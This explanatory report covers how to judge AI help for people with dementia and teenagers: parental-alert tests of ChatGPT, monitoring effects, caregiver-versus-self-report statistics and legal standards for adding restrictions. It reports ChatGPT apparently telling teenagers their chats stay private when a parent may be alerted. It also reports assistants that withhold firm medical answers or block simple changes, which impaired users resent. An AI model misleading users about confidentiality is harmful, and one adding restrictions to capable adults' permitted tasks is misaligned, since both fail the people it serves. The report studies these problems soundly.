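Caregivers may assume that all is well if an alert system sends them nothing. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested that assumption in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers created more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts for invented teenagers, linked each one to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert.

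Alerts did arrive in tests that ran for weeks. Before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026, testers sent 990 prompts from one account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, both within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither included the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as testing continued.

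One alert can reasonably cover many messages on the same subject, so two alerts from 450 prompts can't be read as a detection rate. The absence of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but history wasn't the only difference between the accounts. The new accounts were also newly linked and free, while the accounts that produced alerts were on paid plans.

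OpenAI disputes the findings. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company told reporters that checking a parent's identity can delay linking by several hours, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The institute replied that some of the accounts that produced no alert had been linked for more than three hours. Without a count of those accounts, it is hard to know how many of the missing alerts the delay explains. Either way, the absence of an alert isn't evidence that a conversation went well. By comparison, the institute says that in its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

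### How being watched changes the record

People may ask an assistant different things once they know that a relative can read the conversation. The evidence on AI is anecdotal. One parent in the Reddit study who checked chat logs knew that their daughter was deleting some of them. Berkane and colleagues argue that a teenager is unlikely to confide in an AI companion while a parent looks on, but they didn't measure this. Some parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires* wanted to monitor less as their children got older, so that teenagers could ask for help with something sensitive without fearing that a parent would review it. There is similar evidence from health research, where adolescents in the telephone survey in the Coombes review admitted to less smoking when a parent was present.

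The loss of privacy also makes it harder for a reviewer to measure how well the assistant works. Suppose the mother asks 100 questions a month, and 20 of them are about money, family or things that frighten her. The assistant gets four of those 20 wrong and four of the other 80, so its error rate is 8 per cent. If she stops asking the 20 sensitive questions when her daughter gets access, the daughter will see four wrong answers in 80, or 5 per cent. The assistant will seem to have improved when it hasn't changed, and the mother will have lost help with the things that trouble her most. These figures are invented, but the error rate would fall in the same way whenever people hold back the questions that an assistant handles worst.

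Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid this effect but would deceive the recipient. ChatGPT may already mislead some users. Tech Times UK quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that ChatGPT assures teenagers it won't tell anybody about their conversations. That isn't reliably true for a teenager with a linked account, since a parent may get an alert.

Dementia complicates this further. The mother may agree on Monday that her daughter can read her conversations and forget by Wednesday. She might then speak as freely as before, which would keep the record natural, but only because she no longer knows her daughter can read it. One agreement at the start isn't enough for someone with dementia. A reminder on the screen would be more honest, even if it makes her more guarded.

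To limit the problem, a reviewer can ask permission to read conversations that have already taken place, since the recipient had them without expecting a reader. People may still refuse to share the most private ones, so the reviewer should record how many they held back. The reviewer can also compare the weeks before and after sharing begins, using only the number, length and broad topics of the conversations. If questions about health or money drop sharply, the later transcripts are a poor guide to normal use. If many families take part, having them start sharing at different times would help separate the effect of sharing from other changes.

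### The case for reading conversations anyway

Some harms are hard to find without reading the conversation. Parents in the Reddit study described finding encouragement towards suicide in a daughter's chat history. They also described a chatbot that had given a child ways to hide an eating disorder. Usage figures would not have revealed either harm, and waiting to see what happened could have been disastrous. Several parents in the interviews recognised the loss of privacy but still thought safety should come first.

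Berkane and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their findings and recommend conversation over more monitoring. Parents can learn about emotional support only if their child chooses to describe it, so they should ask. This advice is good for most teenagers, but it works much less well for the mother, who can't remember the next day what she asked. Unless someone reads the exchange about the tablet, nobody will know that the assistant failed to ask what the tablet was.

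Poor memory therefore strengthens the case for letting someone read the record, but that person doesn't have to be a relative. A pharmacist can check an answer about medicines without knowing the family, and the mother may mind that less. Poor memory also doesn't by itself justify letting anyone read everything. *Understanding Parents' Desires* suggests making privacy the default for children and requiring parents to give a purpose and a time limit when they want to see more. An adult with dementia has at least as strong a claim to that arrangement as a child.

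### What to show the daughter

For the mother's Monday, the best material is the exact wording of a few conversations, together with what the daughter finds in the flat. A summary could leave out the wrong day, and no alert would have gone off. The daughter has already read the answers, so the reviewer should note that her account of Tuesday evening came after reading them. From the next review on, the reviewer could arrange things like this:

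1. **Ask the mother first**, with an example on the screen: "Can your daughter read what it told you about this letter?" Ask again each time, because she may not remember saying yes.
2. **Have the daughter record what she finds**, before she opens the phone.
3. **Show her the full exchanges about appointments and official letters**, including the photograph of the letter. She can compare the assistant's words with the card and the form.
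4. **Send the full exchange about the tablet to the pharmacist.** The daughter should see it too, because she may have to act on it that evening and can find out which tablet it was.
5. **Leave everything else closed**, especially any conversation about the daughter herself.
6. **End the access when the council has the form**, unless the mother agrees to extend it.

If the mother says no, the daughter can still report on the pill box, the card and the form. The reviewer can then ask the mother whether she would let only the pharmacist see the question about the tablet.

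## Measuring agreement and correcting for bias

With answers from a hundred families, a reviewer can measure how far apart caregivers and recipients usually are, whether caregivers lean one way, and how much of the gap a correction can remove. With only one family, the reviewer can only note that the two answers differ. The methods come from medical statistics and, more recently, from research on AI systems that grade other AIs. The figures in this section's worked examples about AI help are invented.

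Suppose 100 recipients who can still answer rate, from 0 to 100, how much an assistant helped them with their letters, and each recipient's caregiver gives their own view on the same scale. Recipients' ratings average 70 and caregivers' average 62. Both sets have a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of the ratings in each set lie within 15 points of its average. The correlation between the two sets is 0.5.

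### Four measures for one set of ratings

The mean difference is 8 points (70 − 62), so caregivers rate the help lower on average. Dividing it by the standard deviation of 15 gives a standardised difference of 0.53, which the reviewer can compare with results from other scales. This is close to the gap in the pooled dementia studies when caregivers gave their own view.

The reviewer needs the limits of agreement, because neither figure shows how far apart the two people in one family may be. These limits give a range that should contain about 95 per cent of the individual differences. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* gives the formula as the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences, and reports that 85 per cent of the studies it reviewed used this method.

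The standard deviation of the differences depends on the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Here it is the square root of 15² + 15² − 2 × 0.5 × 15 × 15, which is 15. The limits of agreement are 8 ± 29.4, or about −21 to 37, so a recipient may rate the help anywhere from 21 points lower to 37 points higher than their caregiver does.

The formula assumes that the differences follow a bell curve and are about equally large at both ends of the scale. The reviewer can check this by plotting each pair's difference against its average. The assumption often fails near the top of a scale, where caregivers have no room to overrate.

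The intraclass correlation (ICC) combines bias and random error in one number. With many pairs, the version for absolute agreement is close to 2 × 112.5 ÷ (225 + 225 + 64), or 0.44, where 112.5 is the covariance (0.5 × 15 × 15), 225 is each group's variance (15²), and 64 is the mean difference squared (8²). Removing the bias entirely would raise the ICC only to 0.50, because most of the disagreement comes from caregivers who are wrong in different directions.

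| Measure | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 8 points | How far caregivers lean, on average |
| Standardised difference | 0.53 | The same lean, in a form comparable across scales |
| Limits of agreement | −21 to 37 points | How far apart two people in one family may be |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.44 | How well ratings match, relative to how much recipients differ from each other |

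Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that readers cannot interpret an ICC unless researchers report which version they used. The consistency version ignores a constant bias, so it would be 0.50 here.

### Why correlation alone misleads

A correlation measures whether recipients who give higher ratings tend to have caregivers who give higher ratings. It doesn't change if every caregiver's rating drops by the same amount, so caregivers who always rated exactly 30 points below their recipients would have a perfect correlation of 1 with them without ever agreeing.

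Correlation also depends on how varied the recipients are. If their ratings and the caregivers' ratings both had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 15, and the gap between each recipient's rating and their caregiver's stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.88 instead of 0.5. The ICC would also rise, to 0.84. Caregivers could therefore seem to be better judges when an assistant is tested on a very mixed group than when it is tested on people who are all fairly satisfied.

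Even when correlation is high and there is no average bias, individual errors can be large enough to matter. *Disease-specific quality of life after thoracoscopic repair of esophageal atresia* (Łosin, Lotkowska and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 12 children born with a gap in the gullet with ratings from a parent of each. On a scale from 0 to 4, the correlation was 0.83 and the mean difference was 0.000. But the limits of agreement were −0.62 to 0.62, so a parent's rating could differ from their child's by more than the standard deviation of the children's own scores (0.56). With only 12 pairs, each limit is uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction.

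### A European study of 1,330 pairs

Real dementia data closely resemble the invented set. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* used answers from eight countries on a questionnaire scored from 13 to 52. People with dementia averaged 33.2 (standard deviation 6.1), and caregivers, who gave their own view of the person's quality of life, averaged 29.8 (standard deviation 5.5). The 3.4-point difference is 0.56 of the standard deviation for people with dementia.

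The researchers decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 3 points in either direction. This was half a standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference that matters to patients. When they subtracted the caregiver's score from the recipient's, the limits of agreement ran from −8.5 to 15.7. If the differences follow a bell curve, only about a third of the pairs were within the acceptable range.

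Removing the bias does little to improve agreement, as the results by setting show. The mean difference was 4.7 points at home, where family members answered, and 1 point in care homes, where staff answered. But the limits of agreement in care homes still ran from −11.4 to 13.4. By the same bell-curve calculation, 29 per cent of pairs at home and 36 per cent in care homes differed by 3 points or less. The study can't show whether the smaller bias in care homes came from the staff or the setting, because no relatives rated the residents there.

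Averages can also be similar when individual answers are almost unrelated. On "life as a whole", where 4 was the best answer, recipients averaged 2.6 and caregivers 2.4, but kappa was 0.02.

The researchers also criticise how others have measured agreement on this questionnaire. Of 14 earlier papers reporting a level of agreement, almost all relied on correlations or on tests of the difference between averages. Bosboom and colleagues calculated limits of agreement, and concluded that agreement was acceptable because no more than 5 per cent of their pairs fell outside the limits. But the limits always contain about 95 per cent of pairs, however bad the agreement is. Agreement is acceptable only if the limits are narrow enough, and one of Bosboom's ranges was more than 24 points wide. The European researchers go too far when they dismiss ICCs along with other correlations, since the version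 for absolute agreement does fall when caregivers consistently rate higher or lower.

Before seeing the data, a reviewer of AI help should decide how large a difference between caregivers' and recipients' ratings is acceptable. If a 10-point drop in ratings would lead developers to change the assistant, caregivers whose ratings routinely differ from recipients' by 20 points can't tell them whether one recipient's experience has worsened that much.

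### Yes-or-no answers

Many surveys of AI help only ask whether an answer helped. Here are the invented answers of 100 other pairs.

| | Caregiver says yes | Caregiver says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient says yes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Recipient says no | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The two people give the same answer in 72 per cent of pairs. If their answers were unrelated, both would still say yes in 54.4 per cent of pairs (0.80 × 0.68) and no in 6.4 per cent (0.20 × 0.32), a total of 60.8 per cent. Actual agreement is 11.2 percentage points higher, out of a possible 39.2, so kappa is 0.29.

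Kappa is low here partly because most recipients said yes, just as it was low when nearly every patient wanted the stroke drug. In this table, caregivers agree with 75 per cent of the recipients who said yes and 60 per cent of those who said no. If those rates held in a group where half the recipients said yes, overall agreement would fall to 67.5 per cent but kappa would rise to 0.35. Geijer and colleagues say that, for this reason, kappas from different studies can't be reliably compared.

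Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when most answers fall in one category. For this table, AC1 would be 0.54. Using AC1 doesn't make the caregivers better judges, and the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate", don't apply to it.

The two match rates are more useful to a reviewer than either coefficient. The 60 per cent rate matters more, because it means caregivers thought the assistant had helped 8 of the 20 people who said it hadn't.

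The match rates can also correct a total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978, first used for medical tests, to AI systems that mark other systems' answers right or wrong. Carried over to caregivers, it is:

share of recipients who would say yes = (caregivers' yes share + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.60 − 1)

For the pairs in the table, the formula gives (0.68 − 0.40) ÷ 0.35, or 80 per cent. This must equal the recipients' true share because the match rates came from the same pairs. The formula is useful when recipients can't answer. If the caregivers of 200 such people say yes 60 per cent of the time, the estimate is 57 per cent.

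However, the confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from 17 to 91 per cent. It is this wide because the 60 per cent match rate comes from only 20 recipients, and dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the numerator. More pairs would narrow the interval, especially pairs in which the recipient said no. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten known cases of each kind to find out where more cases would help most.

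### Predicting a self-report from a caregiver's rating

For ratings on a scale, the reviewer can use the 100 pairs to work out what a recipient would probably have said. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a 2026 review, includes this approach among the ways to correct measurements with a known error: collect the better measurement for some people, learn how the two are related, and apply the result to everyone else. A regression line through the invented ratings gives:

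predicted self-report = 70 + 0.5 × (caregiver's rating − 62)

The 0.5 is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 1 here. A caregiver rating of 50 is 12 points below the caregivers' average, so the predicted recipient rating is 6 points below the recipients' average, or 64.

The predictions for the whole group average 70, so the formula has corrected the average, but the individual prediction is still poor. Its errors have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), or 13, so the recipient's own rating would be 64, give or take about 25. Without asking the caregiver, the reviewer could guess 70 for everybody and be right to within about 29 points, so the caregiver's rating has reduced the margin of error by only 4 points.

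The regression produces smaller individual errors than adding 8 points to every caregiver's rating, which would turn the 50 into 58. Both methods correct the average, but adding 8 points leaves individual errors as large as those from guessing 70 for everybody. The regression does better because it accounts for the likelihood that a very low rating is partly a caregiver's mistake.

The drawback of regression is that its predictions vary too little, with a standard deviation of only 7.5, half that of the real self-reports. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of recipients would rate the help below 50. The formula would predict a rating that low for fewer than 1 per cent, so a reviewer using it to count dissatisfied recipients would miss nearly all of them.

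*Does linear equating improve prediction in mapping?* describes a remedy called linear equating, which stretches the predictions until they have the same average and spread as the real answers. This turns the 64 back into 58. The count of people below 50 then comes out about right, though it will often include the wrong people, so linear equating is better for estimating how many people are badly served, while regression is better for estimating one person's answer.

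Score conversions have the same weakness in practice, even when no proxy is involved. Hartmann, Liegl and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Standardized Assessment of Outcomes in Back Pain*, tested four published methods for predicting patients' scores on one questionnaire from their own answers to another. Among 1,073 patients, the best formula had an average error of 1.1 points on a 100-point disability scale, but 90 per cent of individual errors fell between −15.7 and 21.3 points. The regression formulas overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones, while a table matching the two questionnaires' score distributions did so less.

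Any correction also assumes that caregivers make the same errors about people who can't answer as about people who can. That is doubtful in dementia, where the gap between caregivers' and recipients' ratings grows as the disease gets worse. Suppose recipients with severe dementia would average 70 if they could answer, but their caregivers' ratings average 50. The formula would estimate the recipients' average at 64, which is still 6 points too low.

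Adding more facts about the caregiver probably won't improve the correction for bias much. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, the recipient's symptoms, functioning and education, together with the setting, explained only 13 per cent of the variation in the differences between recipients' and caregivers' ratings. For family caregivers at home, the figure was 8 per cent, even with the caregiver's burden, health and relationship to the recipient included.

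For studies that mix recipients' own answers with caregivers' answers, Lapin and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation in different ways to see whether the result holds. Suppose that 60 recipients rate the assistant themselves, averaging 70, and that 40 others have only a caregiver's rating, averaging 55. The overall average is 70 without the caregivers' ratings, 64 with their raw ratings and 68.6 with those ratings corrected by the regression. The choice of correction matters only if the three figures lead the reviewer to different conclusions, in which case the report on the assistant should include all three.

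### What a second caregiver adds

Asking a second caregiver helps only a little. If each caregiver's ratings correlate at 0.5 with the recipient's and at 0.6 with the other caregiver's, their average correlates with the recipient's at 0.5 ÷ √((1 + 0.6) ÷ 2), or about 0.56. The uncertainty in predicting an individual recipient's rating then falls from about 25 points to about 24.

The gain is small because the caregivers share many of their mistakes. If caregivers correlated at 0.6 with each other, even the average of a very large number of them would only reach 0.65. If two caregivers correlated at only 0.35, as relatives and care-home staff did in Robertson and colleagues' study, their average would reach 0.61, provided each was still as good a judge individually.

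### The limit set by unreliable answers

Some disagreement would remain even if caregivers understood recipients perfectly, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of answers that reflects real differences and not random error. It runs from 0 to 1, and the highest correlation two sets of answers can reach is normally the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

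If self-reports have a reliability of 0.7 and caregivers' ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 is then two-thirds of that maximum, so it would be unfair to compare it with 1.

These reliabilities are realistic for a good questionnaire. *Item distribution, internal consistency, and structural validity of the German version*, a study of the DEMQOL dementia questionnaire, reports reliabilities of about 0.71 for self-reports and 0.88 for caregiver reports on questions about positive emotions, and about 0.80 and 0.79 on questions about negative emotions. With either pair, the correlation between self-reports and caregiver reports can be at most 0.79. These figures only show how consistently people answered related questions in one sitting. Answers from people with moderate to severe dementia can change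 a lot between sittings, so the real maximum is probably lower.

Unreliable self-reports also make predictions look worse than they are. At a reliability of 0.7, random error in the recipient's own rating accounts for part of the 25-point uncertainty in the prediction of 64. The uncertainty is about 20 points if the reviewer wants to know the recipient's settled opinion rather than the exact number they would give that day. Hartmann and colleagues similarly note that, even with a reliability of 0.90, a back pain patient's answers to the same questionnaire on two occasions could differ by about 16 points.

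A single button rating of one AI answer is probably much less reliable than a questionnaire, but averaging several ratings helps. If one rating had a reliability of 0.4, the average of four similar ratings would have a reliability of 0.73.

### Converting DEMQOL scores

*Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (Smith, Hendriks and colleagues, 2020) includes a table for converting a caregiver's DEMQOL score into an estimated self-report. The table is based on answers from 1,434 people at 78 English memory clinics and 1,030 of their family caregivers.

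The recipients' form has 28 questions and the caregivers' form has 31, with 15 questions on both. The researchers left out the questions on positive emotions, which didn't fit with the rest, so the table uses 23 questions from the recipients' form and 26 from the caregivers'. They then used a Rasch model, which assumes that a person's answer depends on their quality of life and on how hard it is to answer that question favourably. They placed the questions from both forms on one scale, using recipients' answers to the shared questions as the anchor.

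The conversion table pairs scores that represent the same point on that scale. A score of 40 on the recipients' form and 50 on the caregivers' form both correspond to 59 out of 100. A reviewer who has only the caregiver's 50 would record an estimated self-report of 40. The two forms have different questions and maximum scores, so the smaller number doesn't mean a lower rating.

Smith and colleagues found that the caregiver and self-report forms measure the same thing, and concluded that the conversion table gives a reliable estimate of a missing self-report. That conclusion seems too strong. The table corrects for differences between the forms, but if a caregiver thinks a recipient's life is worse than the recipient does, the converted score will still be too low. The analysis also doesn't show how close a converted score is to the recipient's own score.

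Impairment in the sample was also mild. Of the people with a recorded cognitive test, 41 per cent scored above the usual cut-off for dementia, and only about half of the whole sample later received a diagnosis. Smith and colleagues don't know at what stage of dementia the conversion stops working, and they recommend giving both forms whenever the person can still answer.

A reviewer of AI help is unlikely to have enough questions or families to build such a table. Using identical questions on both forms is still worth copying, because otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether answers differ because of the people or the wording.

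### Comparing two assistants

Bias can be harmless if the reviewer only wants to know which of two assistants is better. For example, if recipients give assistant A an average of 70 and assistant B an average of 66, and caregivers rate both 8 points lower, A is still 4 points ahead.

Caregiver bias doesn't cancel out in a comparison of two assistants if caregivers react differently to them. For example, one assistant might be more cautious and keep telling people to check with a pharmacist or a relative. Recipients could find this tiresome, while caregivers find it reassuring.

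| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' average | 70 | 66 | A, by 4 |
| Caregivers' average | 62 | 68 | B, by 6 |
| Prediction from A's formula | 70 | 73 | B, by 3 |

Caregivers' scores are 8 points too low for A and 2 points too high for B. This 10-point difference in bias outweighs A's real 4-point lead and reverses the ranking. The last row shows that the regression formula doesn't fix this if the reviewer fits it to A's users and applies it to B's. Adding more caregivers wouldn't fix it either.

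*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with AI judges. Two judges marked the answers of two smaller models. Fiedler measured each judge's quality with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers marked right plus the share of wrong answers marked wrong, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell right from wrong scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using the rates from only one model, a comparison favoured the weaker model with high confidence.

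A low J makes the problem worse because the correction divides by J. The caregivers in the yes-or-no table have a J of 0.75 + 0.60 − 1, or 0.35. If their match rates differ between two assistants, a shared correction will multiply the resulting error by nearly three. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting how uncertain the difference is.

The reviewer can check for this with a small number of self-reports from each assistant's users. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose such a test for AI judges, in which evaluators learn the correction on one system and then check whether its average error is zero on each of the others. They tried it on five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The correction carried over to three of the others but failed on the unhelpful one, and the test detected the failure. They used a stronger AI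 model's ratings as the standard of truth, not people's, so the result supports the statistical method but provides little evidence about human judges.

In the invented example, A's formula predicts an average of 73 for B, but B's users average 66. Self-reports from 30 of B's users would usually reveal this 7-point error. To detect a 3-point error as reliably, the reviewer would need about 150, even if A's formula were exactly right for A. If A's formula fails the test, the reviewer should work out a separate formula for B from B's own pairs. If none of B's users can answer for themselves, the reviewer can't test the formula and can only report that caregivers preferred B.

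## Acting on a disagreement between caregiver and recipient

Suppose on Tuesday evening the reviewer asks both women whether the mother should keep using the assistant. The mother says it helps her and she wants to keep it as it is. The daughter, who has just seen the blank form and the wrong appointment day, says it isn't helping. She wants a lock that holds back its answers about medicines, appointments or official letters until she has approved them. A statistical correction can't settle this, because it describes groups of families. The reviewer has to find out why these two people disagree, and then someone has to decide whether to add the lock.

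### Five reasons for a gap

The table lists common explanations for a disagreement, the sign that would support each, and another possible cause of that sign. The signs are inferred from the health research, and nobody has tested them on disagreements about AI.

| Explanation | Supporting sign | Other possible cause of that sign |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is unaware of a difficulty | They deny a problem even with the evidence in front of them | Embarrassment, or faulty evidence |
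| The recipient has adapted to the condition | They describe the difficulty accurately but don't mind it | They have given up on getting better help |
| The caregiver is projecting distress | The caregiver rates everything low, including things that records show went well | A real problem that the records don't cover |
| The two see the person in different settings | Their accounts fit together once each gives times and places | One of them has the time or place wrong |
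| The two want different things | They agree on what happened but not on whether it was good | One of them hasn't understood the consequences |

A reviewer can easily mistake forgetting for unawareness. If the reviewer shows the mother the council's form and she says she must have forgotten it, her memory has failed but she recognises the problem. If she insists she always deals with her post the day it arrives, she probably doesn't know she has stopped. A reminder may be enough for someone who knows she forgets, but someone who sees no problem may ignore it.

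A person who has adapted to their decline may sound just as cheerful as one who is unaware of it. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed a 69-year-old man with moderate cognitive impairment about AI systems that restrict what they tell him. He said the restrictions would once have made him quite angry, but now he could feel his mind slowing down, and "this kind of limited information is just right for me". He knew about his decline, so it would be wrong to dismiss his approval as a lack of awareness.

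Some evidence for projection comes from research on children. Martinez, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms*, found in data on 11,832 young Americans that caregivers with more symptoms of depression also reported more symptoms in the child. They cite an earlier study in which caregivers' ratings of a child's happiness matched the caregivers' own happiness more closely than the child's self-report. Children of depressed parents may really have more symptoms, which would explain the first finding without projection. The happiness finding is harder to explain that way, although a parent and child can also be unhappy for the same reason.

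Several of these explanations can be true in the same family. The daughter may be tired and worried, and also right about the form.

### When disagreement is information

Psychologists who study children's mental health routinely collect reports from parents, teachers and the children themselves. These reports rarely match, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether to treat the disagreement as error. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 that found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants. A review of 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014 found the same average. A correlation of 0.28 means that one person's report accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in another's.

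De Los Reyes and colleagues use a framework called the Operations Triad Model to interpret such reports. It distinguishes three situations:

- **Converging Operations:** the reports lead to the same conclusion.
- **Diverging Operations:** the reports differ because the person's behaviour differs between the places where the informants see them. The disagreement is information.
- **Compensating Operations:** the reports differ because of a fault in the measurement, such as a biased informant or a poor questionnaire. The disagreement is error.

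*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* gives the example of a parent and a teacher who disagree about a child's hyperactivity. If the child is restless at school and calm at home, both are right, and averaging their ratings would suggest mild restlessness, which neither has observed.

Researchers can't tell from the two reports alone whether a disagreement is informative or just an error, so they need a check that depends on neither informant. In one study that De Los Reyes and colleagues describe, researchers compared parents' and teachers' reports of young children's disruptive behaviour with independent observations of the children. When only the teacher or only the parent reported disruption, the observed behaviour also tended to depend on the setting, which rater bias alone would not explain.

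Other evidence is less clear. Among adolescents in acute psychiatric care, those whose parents reported much more anxiety and low mood than the adolescents did were more likely to be given antipsychotic drugs or locked in seclusion. De Los Reyes and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap revealed something about the adolescents. But staff may have chosen those treatments because of what the parents told them. Martinez and colleagues cite a finding that adolescents with this kind of gap were also more often suicidal on admission, which is harder to explain by the parents' influence on staff.

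One informant may also be more accurate about the present and another about the future. In another study that Martinez and colleagues cite, young people's own reports were better at detecting a current episode of depression, while caregivers' reports were better at predicting a future one. By analogy, the mother may be the better judge of whether she is calm now, and the daughter may be the better judge of whether a deadline will cause trouble in three weeks.

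De Los Reyes and colleagues call the case for treating disagreement as information "open and shut", but they object specifically to statistical techniques that treat every difference between informants as a fault, and they accept that some differences do contain bias. Their argument fits questions about AI where both informants may be right, as when a mother is at ease with the assistant in the afternoon and her daughter finds her muddled in the evening. It fits less well when only one answer can be right, such as whether an appointment is on Wednesday or Thursday.

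### Safeguards that caregivers like and users resent

Meng and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, is the closest evidence on how caregivers and recipients differ over AI. It covered 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment who used chatbots for medical questions, memory-training programs, health apps or AI companions. The researchers interviewed 31 of them for 35 to 55 minutes each, and interviewed a caregiver about each of the other 14. According to the paper's text, the caregivers were seven doctors and seven relatives, but its list of caregivers shows six doctors and eight relatives.

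Many of the systems had safeguards. When one man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a second person's face before allowing the change. Another system told a user to show its answer to his daughter instead of deciding alone. Others refused to give firm medical answers, broke tasks into many small steps, cut long conversations short or warned that they were recording.

Caregivers approved of these measures, mainly because they reduced the risk of acting on bad information and made a human accountable. One doctor said that hospitals tend to build in human intervention because their patients are more vulnerable than other users. But the four caregivers the paper quotes most directly praising the safeguards are all doctors. Relatives may be less enthusiastic because, unlike doctors, they would have to be at home to show their face to a phone.

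Nearly all the mildly impaired users and many of the moderately impaired ones had objections, though the paper gives no exact counts. One man complained of having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." He wasn't against caution in general, since he trusted a system more because it had sent him to a doctor about his dizziness instead of guessing. A woman said the accessibility features had themselves become big barriers because they turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

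The accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no such complaints, and Meng and colleagues suggest several reasons. Severely impaired people used AI less often and for simpler things, such as finding out what to do next. Some may have adapted, as the 69-year-old did, while others may no longer have been able to recognise or express a problem. In some cases the caregiver did all the tapping, so the person didn't have to deal with the frustrating steps.

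The study's design adds another reason, which is clear from who spoke for whom:

| Impairment | Spoke for themselves | Caregiver spoke for them |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 22 | 0 |
| Moderate | 9 | 3 |
| Severe | 0 | 11 |

Meng and colleagues used caregivers' accounts only as evidence of how the person used the system and what the caregiver saw. They removed or reworded statements about the person's inner state, and drew conclusions about autonomy and feelings only from the 31 people they had interviewed. This follows the principle behind the FDA's preference for observer reports, and it kept caregivers' guesses from being reported as recipients' opinions. But accounts of severely impaired people could then include visible protest, such as pushing the phone away, but not silent resentment. The study therefore can't show whether people resent safeguards less as their impairment gets worse.

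A reviewer who hears no complaints from severely impaired users should check who was able to complain. Meng and colleagues recommend asking people while their impairment is still mild, and independently examining caregivers' agreement at later stages.

### Four standards for deciding about the lock

Knowing why two people disagree doesn't settle what to do. The mother might understand all the risks the daughter describes and still not want the lock. Law and ethics have several standards for making such a decision, and they can lead to different answers.

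The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult can make a given decision. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show that she is unable. She needs to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Retaining it for a short time can be enough. So if the mother understands that the assistant may be wrong about her tablets and still refuses the lock, the decision is hers, even if she has forgotten the discussion by the next morning.

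If she can't make the decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests. That person must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and whether a less restrictive option would work. They must also consult people who care for her, where practicable and appropriate. They should therefore take the daughter's opinion into account, but being a carer doesn't by itself give the daughter the final say.

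The best argument for this standard is that it protects people who can't see a danger, while still requiring the decision-maker to find out what those people would want. Its weakness is that the Act doesn't rank the factors it lists, so a decision-maker can note the mother's wishes and then override them, provided they reasonably believe the result is best for her. In a family, the person deciding is often also the carer, so the duty to consult carers does little to check that person's judgment.

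The Act's official code of practice dates from 2007 and offers professionals little help with chatbots. The legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes it as out of date in significant ways. The Supreme Court changed the test for deprivation of liberty in 2026, but the duties to assess capacity, consult and consider less restrictive options still apply, according to Chambers' *Supreme Court judgment on deprivation of liberty*.

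**Best interpretation of will and preferences.** The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, rejects best interests as a standard for adults. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) argues that states should help people make their own decisions and stop letting others decide for them. When significant efforts fail to establish what someone wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" should guide the decision. For the lock, this means asking what the mother's words, habits and behaviour suggest she wants, even if her daughter thinks something else would be better for her.

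This standard makes it harder for a relative to present their own wishes as the person's good. It also gives weight to people who express themselves without words. But Skowron, a legal scholar, objects that the committee has given little guidance on what a best interpretation is, and warns against treating "best" as "true". As with as-the-person questions, relatives who try to work out what a patient would choose are often wrong. The mother's past and present wishes may also conflict. Governments have interpreted the convention in very different ways, and documents collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025) show that the committee was still urging countries to abolish substitute decision-making in 2025.

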